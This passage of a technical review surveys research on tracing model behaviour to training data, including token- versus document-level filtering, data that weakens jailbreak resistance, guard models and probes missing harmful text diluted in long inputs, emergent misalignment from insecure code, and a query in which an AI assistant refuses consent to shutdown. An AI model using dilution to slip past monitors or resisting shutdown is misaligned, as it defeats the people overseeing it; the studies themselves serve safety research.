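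### Redundant, or already there?

Redundancy among training examples does not fully explain the other failures. Removing a quarter of the data may leave plenty of examples that present both sides of a question, but if the behaviour depended on those examples, it would disappear when the training data contained none of them. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the starting model on coding problems alone, and it still presented both sides of arguments and leaned liberal. The other behaviours apart from refusal also appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker.

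They also stripped every bold marker from the training text and trained again, but the new model used bold in as many of its answers as before. This matters for the choice of unit because better token scores couldn't have improved on that edit. The markers are easy to find, so the edit removed exactly the right tokens and nothing else.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Every example, including the coding problems, may contribute a little to the effect. Or the model may already have the behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant persona that almost any chat training elicits.

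They consider the second more likely for OLMo 3, and several results support it. The starting model rarely acts as an assistant, giving a usable answer only 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after their fine-tuning. When they began the starting model's reasoning with the word "Okay", all the behaviours except refusal moved towards their level in the fine-tuned model, and some reached it. They also cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and had the starting model continue it. The starting model usually produced the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

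Elicitation and redundancy overlap as explanations, because the starting model must have learned these behaviours from earlier training data. OLMo's mid-training data include Tulu 3, an older chat collection that its developers reused to make the fine-tuning data. Similar examples may therefore occur in both stages, and removing them from the fine-tuning data leaves those the model saw in mid-training.

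To reduce this overlap, Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removal tests starting from a version of the model saved before mid-training. Removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10 percent. But this model needed four times as much training to act as an assistant, and models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants. The rerun is therefore only weak evidence of redundancy between stages.

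Refusal behaved differently. Training on code didn't increase it, and starting with "Okay" didn't bring it out. When the researchers supplemented the coding problems with the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe rated highest for refusal, refusal returned. They could therefore both remove and restore refusal by changing identifiable examples.

The result for validating feelings remains unexplained. The starting model didn't readily validate feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught the behavior, but removing the flagged data and training again from that model didn't work. The scoring methods may have missed the relevant examples, or the model may have learned the sympathetic tone from examples that don't contain the validating phrase.

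### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had more success in another retraining study, *Follow the Gradient*. They searched all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 for ones that look harmless but make a model easier to jailbreak.

Their method gives each whole example one score. It computes the example's gradients in only the last four blocks of a small model, compresses them, and measures how closely they match the gradients of about 43,000 unsafe answers, without using curvature. Leaving out most of the network made it fast enough to process the full data set in about an hour on eight processors. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 20 percent of examples, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned several larger models on it.

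The table shows the success rate of GCG, a standard attack, averaged over three training runs. GCG searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, gets a model to comply.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
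| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Most measures of ability stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

The judge's results at 20 percent understate what it can do. Tulu 3 contains little that is openly harmful, so the judge soon ran out of clear cases and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed almost the same share, 15.4 to 15.6 percent, from each of three mathematics collections. A fairer comparison uses each method's best setting, which Reddy and colleagues measured on Llama 3.2 1B:

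| Share of data removed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge's best result is 35.0 percent and the gradient method's is 30.3 percent. When up to 10 percent of the data is removed, the two methods' results are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of one to two points. When 40 percent is removed, both models are at least as easy to attack as the model trained on all the data, presumably because the researchers had begun to remove data that supports safety.

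This success contradicts the OLMo results less than it seems to. Resistance to jailbreaks depends on refusing harmful requests, and refusal was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter.

It is still unclear what makes the removed examples harmful. They more often contained Python error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they didn't remove any one type by itself and retrain. They propose doing so for the error messages, which would be a useful test of whether the harm comes from a passage or the whole example. An error message is a short span inside a longer example, so if it causes the harm, deleting only that span should help as much as deleting the whole example.

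Training on the harmless-looking examples alone can also make a model easier to attack. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Luxi He and colleagues used gradients to choose 100 harmless-looking examples and fine-tuned a model on only those. Attacks then succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on 100 random examples. Training on only the chosen examples avoids the problem of redundancy, because no other copies are present to hide their effect. But it can't show how much safety a developer would gain by removing the same 100 examples from a large data set.

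### A signal that appears only after bad training

Reddy and colleagues also tested their scores on a case of emergent misalignment caused by insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, using the model's later harmful answers to unrelated questions as the query. They then measured the probability that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were no better than guessing.

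| Model used for scoring | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

If the insecure programs had masked one another by distorting the model, they should have stood out more in the model that hadn't trained on them. Instead, training on the insecure code made its connection to the harmful answers easier to detect. However, the signal is weak in Qwen, and the researchers did not remove the highest-scoring programs and train again, so this part of the paper shows only an association.

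### Changing examples instead of deleting them

When deleting examples has little effect, the method may have chosen the wrong examples, or deletion may have been the wrong way to use them. To separate these possibilities, Luo and colleagues applied several changes to the same examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, took the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, and retrained four models with the data in a fixed order.

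Deleting the flagged examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. It worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Using half or twice as many examples didn't help.

Rewriting the responses worked much better. The researchers kept each instruction and replaced its response with one saying that the model couldn't answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

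| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the examples with either the highest or the lowest influence scores increased abstention, while rewriting random examples had much less effect. This supports using the scores to find relevant examples, but not to tell whether an example encourages or discourages the behaviour, because the original examples in the two groups were predicted to have opposite effects.

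Relevance may explain much of the advantage. Many of the selected instructions were themselves unanswerable, such as a request for the social security number of a fictional character, and pairing "I can't answer that" with such a request teaches abstention better than pairing it with an ordinary question. Luo and colleagues checked this by selecting the examples for which the model's internal states most strongly signalled an unanswerable question. Rewriting those to abstain increased abstention less than rewriting the original selection did, perhaps because many already had a response that declined to answer.

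Rewriting, like IF-Guide's penalty, teaches the model something new, so its success doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour. The deletion runs are a more direct test, and they showed no reliable effect from removing up to 5 percent of the data. Redundancy in the data could explain this, as could abilities the models had before fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they studied refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, the model's safety score was 0.79 with the original data. Deleting either group of 1,600 examples left it at 0.78, while rewriting the highest-scoring group as refusals raised it to 0.88. The rewriting also made the model refuse harmless requests, and its score on a test of such mistakes fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

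## Filtering by token and filtering by document

Most of the retraining tests so far chose data by influence score, so a poor result could come from a bad estimate or from the wrong unit of text. Filtering by content avoids influence estimates. A classifier labels the training text by subject, and the developer removes text on unwanted subjects. If the same kind of classifier labels whole documents in one run and single tokens in another, comparing the two runs comes much closer to isolating the effect of the unit.

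Rathi and Radford (2026) made this comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. An ideal filter would leave a model with no medical knowledge but still good at biology, the closest subject they wanted to preserve.

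The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The medicine category covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and infectious disease, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

### Labelling single tokens

A language model can easily judge whether a page is about medicine, but there is no obvious source of labels for single tokens. Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic:

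1. Claude models described each feature of an autoencoder for the open model Gemma 2 9B and picked out the medical ones. About 600 had descriptions reliable enough to use.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
3. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and kept spreading until nothing changed. This step is meant to catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only the word "catheter".
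4. Running the autoencoder on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used that.

The token classifier uses two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left, so it can use context from both sides to determine whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. The document classifier uses the same two models and was trained on the same 128,000 documents, but its labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.

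Rathi and Radford then filtered tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps the flagged tokens as context but ignores the model's loss on them. A token's influence score estimates the effect of this change. Loss masking is unrelated to masking in the statistical sense. Removal also ignores the loss, but replaces each flagged token with a placeholder so the model never sees the original token.

### The trade-off between medicine and biology

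In the cleanest comparison, Rathi and Radford varied each classifier's threshold to filter between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. At any given loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

Filtering by document is imprecise because medical text is scattered across most web pages, often in small amounts. According to the token classifier, 77 percent of documents contain some medical tokens, and 37 percent are more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so it discarded about one harmless token for every medical one. At least 59 percent of all documents stayed in the training data with some medical tokens in them, though the token classifier probably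 flagged some of those tokens wrongly.

The advantage grew with model size. To measure it, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest models, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation used with token removal and about 1/30 of that used with document filtering.

The difference looks larger in these ratios than in the loss itself, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown raises loss by 56 percent and a 30-fold slowdown raises it by 19 percent. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to involve extrapolation. The smallest model in the series used very roughly a thousandth of the computation of the largest, so the researchers trained no model with as little as 1/7,000.

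The test text also favours token filtering, because Rathi and Radford trimmed it with their own token-labelling method. The medical loss is therefore measured on the kind of token the filter was built to remove.

### Questions, answers and refusals

Question-based tests avoid that problem. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on one of those sets and on a third set of medical questions. Token filtering also slightly reduced accuracy in biology, but not in other subjects.

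Token filtering harmed the models' free-form answers to health questions far more than document filtering did. It made correct answers at least ten times rarer than they were with no filtering. One model trained with token removal recommended "regular lung cleaning" to prevent lung cancer. A model trained with loss masking blamed botulism on bullying and peer pressure. That answer fits bulimia better, and mental illness was among the subjects left in the data.

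To test whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

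Rathi and Radford think that a model trained with token filtering only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. As evidence, small models trained this way were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, although they could still tell either from non-medical text. If they are right, the result may not carry over to abusive text, which consists largely of words that also occur in harmless text.

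### A second study with a smaller gap

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated both kinds of filtering on medicine. It measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal in their largest model took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller ratio. The table also shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions.

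| Parameters | Fine-tuning needed, token removal ÷ document filtering | Added loss on medicine, document / token | Added loss on biology, document / token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.39 / 2.39 | 0.49 / 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.24 / 2.47 | 0.30 / 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.37 / 2.61 | 0.40 / 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 2.16 | 1.27 / 3.04 | 0.44 / 1.01 |

Token removal added roughly twice as much loss as document removal on both medicine and biology. Under both filters, the added loss on medicine was three to four times the added loss on biology, so these figures don't show that token removal is more precise.

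They don't refute the 521-million-parameter curve either, because the thresholds differ. Glarou and Jaggi chose the number of tokens to hide to match a third method, and hid more than their token classifier would have hidden at its most accurate setting. Their document filter was also stricter than Rathi and Radford's. It removed a fifth of the text and caught 99 percent of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. A developer who can do without that much harmless text loses less by filtering whole documents.

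Someone who can fine-tune the model can quickly undo either filter. At 1.03 billion parameters, fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers undid document filtering, and about 230,000 tokens undid token removal.

Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model against medical text instead of only leaving it out, much as IF-Guide does with toxic tokens. In their main setup at 113 million parameters, penalising whole documents made the medical knowledge 3.05 times as hard to restore as document filtering alone did. Penalising only the medical tokens in those documents made it 2.43 or 2.94 times as hard, depending on how the tokens were chosen. But about 73 percent of the tokens in the penalised documents were medical, so penalising only those tokens could spare little harmless text.

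### The more accurate classifier was the worse filter

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 than their token classifier (0.941 compared with 0.894) but was a less useful filter.

The two scores measure accuracy on different tasks. The document classifier is scored as correct if it labels a page medical when Claude does, even if half the page is about something else. If a document classifier for abuse labels the tomato thread harmless, a person who judges pages by their main subject might agree, and the classifier would be scored as correct even though the abusive sentence stayed in the data. Accuracy scores can help a developer choose between two classifiers that label the same unit, but they can't show whether to filter by token or by document.

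Token classifiers were also less affected by poor labels. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document or sentence. The resulting classifiers were only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, and the filters built from them still worked, though they improved less with model size. This probably works because a word like "catheter" appears almost only in medical documents while "the" appears everywhere, so the labeling errors average out. A developer could therefore build a token filter by labeling only documents.

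In another test, weak classifiers built on a very small model labelled data for stronger ones. The strong token classifier outperformed its weak teacher, but the strong document classifier was consistently worse than its teacher. Good labels still help, because randomly flipping even a few of a token classifier's labels made filtering much less effective.

### Dilution when a model reads the whole text

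Developers often use a language model to judge whether a text is harmful. Unlike an influence function, such a model doesn't add up token scores, so it might easily find one abusive sentence in a long page.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless social media posts into numbered lists and asked the models to identify the harmful ones by number. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long in the main tests, and 5 to 50 percent of the posts were harmful.

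Precision and recall for harmful posts rose with the harmful share. The score that weighs harmful and harmless posts equally was highest at a share of about 25 percent, then levelled off or fell as the models began to flag more harmless posts. In a separate test, when the researchers added harmless posts but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, precision and recall both fell. Precision would fall anyway, because a longer list contains more harmless posts that could be flagged by mistake. The fall in recall is better evidence, because the models missed harmful posts that they could find in a shorter list.

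When given a list of posts, the models usually got the number of harmful posts about right but picked the wrong ones. They did best when the harmful posts came first in the list, and usually worst when they came last. When they judged one post at a time, they flagged too many. Llama 3 caught 98 percent of the toxic posts in one collection, but only 28 percent of the posts it flagged were toxic.

Longer texts can be harder to classify for reasons other than dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effects of length and dilution using 15 guard models and settings (guard models are language models trained to flag unsafe text). They placed an unsafe passage among harmless Wikipedia text and, as a control, repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the same length.

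| Text | Unsafe texts flagged at 256 words | Unsafe texts flagged at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage among harmless text | 76% | 25% |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85% | 67.5% |

Length alone lowered detection by about 18 percentage points and harmless filler lowered it by 51, so dilution was the larger problem. The guards caught 74 percent of unsafe passages that made up at least half of a user's prompt, but only 32 percent of those that made up less than half a percent. The abusive sentence makes up 1 percent of the tomato thread, which is close to the lower end of that range.

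This can't be masking in the statistical sense, because a guard model's parameters are fixed before it processes the page, so the harmful passage can't distort them.

Guard models resist dilution better than a plain average would. Across six of them, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the texts became 128 times as long. Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection performance by splitting each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging the text if a guard flagged any chunk. For texts of 32,768 words, this raised the average F1 score from 40 to 79 percent.

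Part of that gain may come from the choice of filler. The researchers had discarded any Wikipedia passage that a guard flagged, which makes false flags on harmless chunks unusually rare. But chunking also helped when the filler was source code, Chinese text or real conversations. With conversations, the F1 score, averaged over all lengths, rose from 47 to 71 percent.

### Averages, windows and single tokens in detectors

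Probes, which read a model's internal states, can score every token in a text and then combine the scores, and the way of combining them acts as a choice of unit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several methods for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes below only on short prompts, then tested them on both short prompts and long ones, which they made by adding a harmful request to a very large amount of code.

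| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The errors follow the pattern that the noise model predicted for pages, windows and tokens. Averaging scores over the whole text misses nearly every long attack. Using the highest single-token scores makes the probe flag almost half of the harmless prompts, because single tokens often score high by chance. Scoring ten-token windows avoids both errors.

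The weighted average also worked once Kramár and colleagues trained it on long prompts. It then missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources. Some of the dilution therefore came from training probes without long texts, not just from averaging.

Averaging can still produce high scores on standard tests. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that averages a model's internal states over every token in a text. Its best version reached an average F1 of 86.7 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 percent for the best existing guard model. But Chen and colleagues point out that developers evaluate guard models almost entirely on short texts, where a harmful passage makes up much of the text. A high score on such benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector would find 20 harmful tokens in a page of 2,000.

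### What a filter by subject leaves behind

A content classifier finds text about a subject, which isn't always the text from which a model learns the unwanted ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier may miss some influential tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can develop unsafe abilities from harmless data that passes filters.

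The gap is likely to be wider for behaviours than for knowledge. Unlike medical text, flattery and the mistranslated examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 switch languages have no distinctive vocabulary.

One alternative is to select tokens by how models respond to them. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes scoring each token with two reference models, one made less safe and the other tuned to be useful. The developer doesn't have to name a subject in advance, but does need examples of the harm to make the less safe model.

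Hiding words also leaves the rest of the sentence in the training data. If a filter hid only the slur in the tomato thread, a model could still learn from the surrounding words that the writer despises somebody. Loss masking leaves even more, because the masked words stay in the context and the model can learn what tends to follow them.

The filtered medical models retained traces of this kind. Rathi and Radford trained a simple probe on each model's internal states to tell medical tokens from others. The probe did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models could barely answer a medical question.

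A model can learn from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from short quotations in English documents. A document filter for French would have had to discard those English documents or keep the quotations.

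## Observations of large models and real corpora

Developers usually start with a behavior they have observed in a model trained on ordinary data, without knowing which documents caused it, whereas a filtering experiment starts with a subject chosen for removal.

### French in a corpus of English pages

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they had removed non-English pages, so they were surprised that the model could translate a little French. A language detector found 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Earlier research on translation without paired sentences had typically used about 500 times as much French.

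GPT-2 translated poorly. BLEU, a standard measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where its good English helped, but the best system that had learned without paired sentences scored 33.5.

Radford and colleagues print some of the passages from which the model could have learned to translate. In one, an English speaker says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and a translation follows in brackets. They did not retrain the model without such passages, so the passages are a plausible but unproven source of the ability.

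The difficulty of finding the 10 megabytes of French would depend heavily on how they were spread over the pages, which averaged about 5,000 bytes each. If the French consisted of whole pages that the filter had missed, there were about 2,000 of them, and a stricter page filter could have caught them. If it consisted of 50-byte quotations, there were about 200,000, each making up 1 percent of its page. Dilution would then hide each quotation, and redundancy would mean that removing any one of them had little effect on the model.

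### Token maps in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Token-level maps of influence in large models go back to Grosse and colleagues, who studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They scored pretraining text in sequences of 512 tokens, split each score into contributions from individual tokens, and coloured the tokens by their contributions.

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 highest-ranked sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The largest model's sequences shared few words with the query, so a reader can't check a highlighted token just by looking for the same word in both texts.

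The maps showed when a sequence's influence came from a single phrase or sentence, but they were harder to read token by token. As in the method of Yu and colleagues, the credit for learning a word goes to the token before it. If the network gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may score highly even though another word matters more. Grosse and colleagues also learned little from the sign of a single token's score. Some of the cancellation inside a document may therefore be noise, rather than passages that encourage a behaviour offsetting passages that discourage it.

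Influence was concentrated, but not in just a handful of sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences supplied 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. This measure is crude because it ignores negative scores, and the researchers suspect it understates the concentration.

A score of 1 predicts that one extra copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. Suppose training raised a completion's log-probability by 20. Even if every contributing sequence scored 0.1, 200 of them would be needed to account for the rise, and removing ten of them would undo only a twentieth of it.

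The highest scores roughly followed a power law, which produces very large values far more often than a normal distribution does. For the shutdown query, the fitted power law has an infinite standard deviation, so the measured standard deviation tends to keep growing as a developer scans more text and finds larger scores. A threshold set at some number of standard deviations would rise with it and miss sequences of moderate influence, much as the value of 1,000 masked the 10 in the earlier sample of zeros. Ranking the sequences avoids this problem.

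### Influence that rests on one or two tokens

Sequences whose influence came from very few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues therefore marked a sequence as spurious if its token scores satisfied

√(τ₁² + … + τ_T²) / (|τ₁| + … + |τ_T|) > 2/3

The ratio is 1 when a single token has all the influence and 1/√k when k tokens share it equally. It is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three, so the rule rejects a sequence whose influence is split equally between two tokens and keeps one where it is split equally among three. An abusive sentence of 20 equally influential tokens would pass, with a ratio of 0.22, but the rule might reject a one-word error, such as "Na" in place of silver. The researchers left open whether the rejected sequences came from errors in the method or from real influence.

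Results from later experiments are mixed. Keeping only the highest token scores helped Yu and colleagues find planted facts, but Coalson and colleagues got a weak result without neighbouring tokens, which suggests that many isolated high scores are noise. Neither group re-examined the kind of sequence that the 2023 rule rejects.

A relevant passage can also score near zero because it gives information in the opposite order from the query, and scoring a different unit of text would not fix this. Grosse and colleagues wrote test sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and scored their influence on a query asking for his name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference. Translation showed the same pattern. For an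 English-to-Mandarin query, a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116, but only 0.030 with the order reversed, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. The researchers caution that this is a finding about influence functions, and that full training might still carry knowledge from one order to the other. If it does, a passage could teach a model something and still score near zero.

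### Highlighting tokens inside retrieved passages

Grosse and colleagues also describe a way to compute token scores without a separate gradient for each token. It moves the parameters a small step towards the query, to θ′ = θ + αH⁻¹∇f(θ), and measures how much more probable each training token becomes:

τₜ ≈ (log p(token t; θ′) − log p(token t; θ)) / α

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses the same symmetry with larger changes to the model. Its method takes ten training steps towards a text that the model generated and, separately, ten steps away from it. A token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two resulting models, and a passage's score is the absolute difference between its average losses.

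The passage score averages the token changes before taking the absolute value, so dilution and cancellation can still keep a passage out of the top ranks, and nobody will look at its highlighted tokens if it ranks low. Dilution is milder than for whole pages because the method scores blocks of 256 tokens, and a 20-token passage makes up about 8 percent of a block.

The experiments used two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the first model wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked passage contained the same phrase, and the method highlighted it. For a generated battle scene, the method retrieved a passage from the book that had supplied the prompt and highlighted "flag", "bullets" and several instances of "I". This result is harder to judge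 because "I" appears in any first-person story.

A retraining test supports the choice of passages. For four outputs of the literary model, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked blocks and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the output rose more than when they removed blocks chosen by keyword search, text embeddings or TrackStar. Because the blocks overlap by half, a removed block's text remains in the neighboring blocks unless those are removed too, which makes the larger rise in loss more impressive.

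The paper reports no such test for the tokens and describes their causal role as unverified. At this scale, researchers could feasibly run one by retraining with the loss on the highlighted tokens ignored, then comparing the result with ignoring the same number of other tokens from the same blocks. The method itself is too slow for large models because it needs two passes over the whole corpus for each output.

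### Averaging over regions of a corpus

Other researchers have moved to units larger than single documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, judged document scores too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support which abilities. They sorted the web pages and scanned documents in OLMo 3 7B's training corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins. The tomato thread would probably fall under "Home & Hobbies" and "Comment Section".

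They drew up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all, with an average length close to the tomato thread's. TrackStar scored each document against the questions in four benchmarks:

- SocialIQA, on everyday social situations
- ARC-Challenge, on scientific reasoning
- the social science questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions
- the science and mathematics questions in MMLU

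They then averaged the scores in each bin and standardised the 576 averages separately for each benchmark.

Averaging helps when an effect is spread over many documents. If document scores contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average of 10,000 scores has a standard deviation of 0.01. The table compares three effects, each measured in standard deviations of the relevant noise.

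| Effect in a bin of 10,000 documents | Signal in one affected document | Signal in the bin's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every document | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 5 in each of 20 documents | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 in each of 20 documents | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Averaging over a bin reveals the first effect, which can't be seen in any single document, but hides the second, which is obvious in each document. The third corresponds to 20 pages like the tomato thread, and can't be found by looking at either single documents or bin averages. Sampling makes rare pages even harder to find, because the study scored only about one in 200 of the classified documents. A bin's average also doesn't show what would happen if the developer removed the whole bin, since individual effects need not add up to the joint effect, as in regression.

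Across the bins, SocialIQA's scores correlated with those of the other three benchmarks at only 0.06 to 0.22, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. The most helpful format was technical documentation for those three and customer support for SocialIQA.

Much of that last result comes from one bin, customer support about literature, which consists largely of short questions and answers from book clubs. Its standardised score for SocialIQA was 16, which contributes 0.67 of the format's average score of 1.07 over 24 topics. TrackStar's rescaling of gradients may favour short documents, which could exaggerate this bin's score.

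This bin also causes mild masking in the statistical sense. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this bin's score of 16 contributes 256 of that, or 44 percent of the variation. Leaving the bin out would shrink the standard deviation by about a quarter and raise the other scores by about a third, so a score of 2.25 would become 3. It would also bring SocialIQA's profile closer to those of the two MMLU sets, where the same bin scored −7.3 and −5.8, though probably not close enough to remove the contrast.

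Matlin and colleagues checked their scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it forgets chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark with forgetting random documents. Forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly lowered SocialIQA accuracy more. Evidence for the same effect was weak on MMLU science and absent on MMLU social science, and on ARC-Challenge the typical difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

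Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so this comparison tests the ranking of documents within a topic. It doesn't test whether the highest-scoring topics matter more than the others, which is what the averages are supposed to show. The comparison does suggest that document scores contain useful information about SocialIQA, despite the noise that led the researchers to average them. Unlearning documents also differs from training without them, because the model has already learned from them.

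TrackStar's results call for some caution. In the Wikipedia experiment with the bidirectional method, one training step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the probability of the output by 8.9 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for random passages and 77.7 percent for the bidirectional method's passages. However, that version of TrackStar left out a correction for the query that Matlin and colleagues included, and the models were far smaller than theirs.

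### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods and found that they seldom pick out the same documents in real data. Such agreement might have let developers trust the result without planted examples. The study scored 1,000 random documents from each fine-tuning data set, and one of its two main measures of agreement was the correlation between complete rankings. Only the two methods based on separate text-embedding models agreed strongly on this measure, and the pattern was the same when the top of the ranking was given more weight.

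The other measure is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents a second method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same family. Across families, it passed 65 percent only when keyword methods were paired with text embeddings.

The pairwise test is lenient because it fits a separate rule for each query, and the rule may reverse the order. Two methods that ranked all documents in opposite orders would count as agreeing perfectly. This may explain why gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other's choices well even though their rankings barely correlated overall. Their rankings could be similar for some queries and reversed for others. A developer who wants to know which documents to remove needs the methods to agree on the direction too.

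Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that four of the methods treated as similar. Keyword search often matched repeated templates in the prompts. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The two kinds of answer share no topic, but in both the model does something other than solve the user's task.

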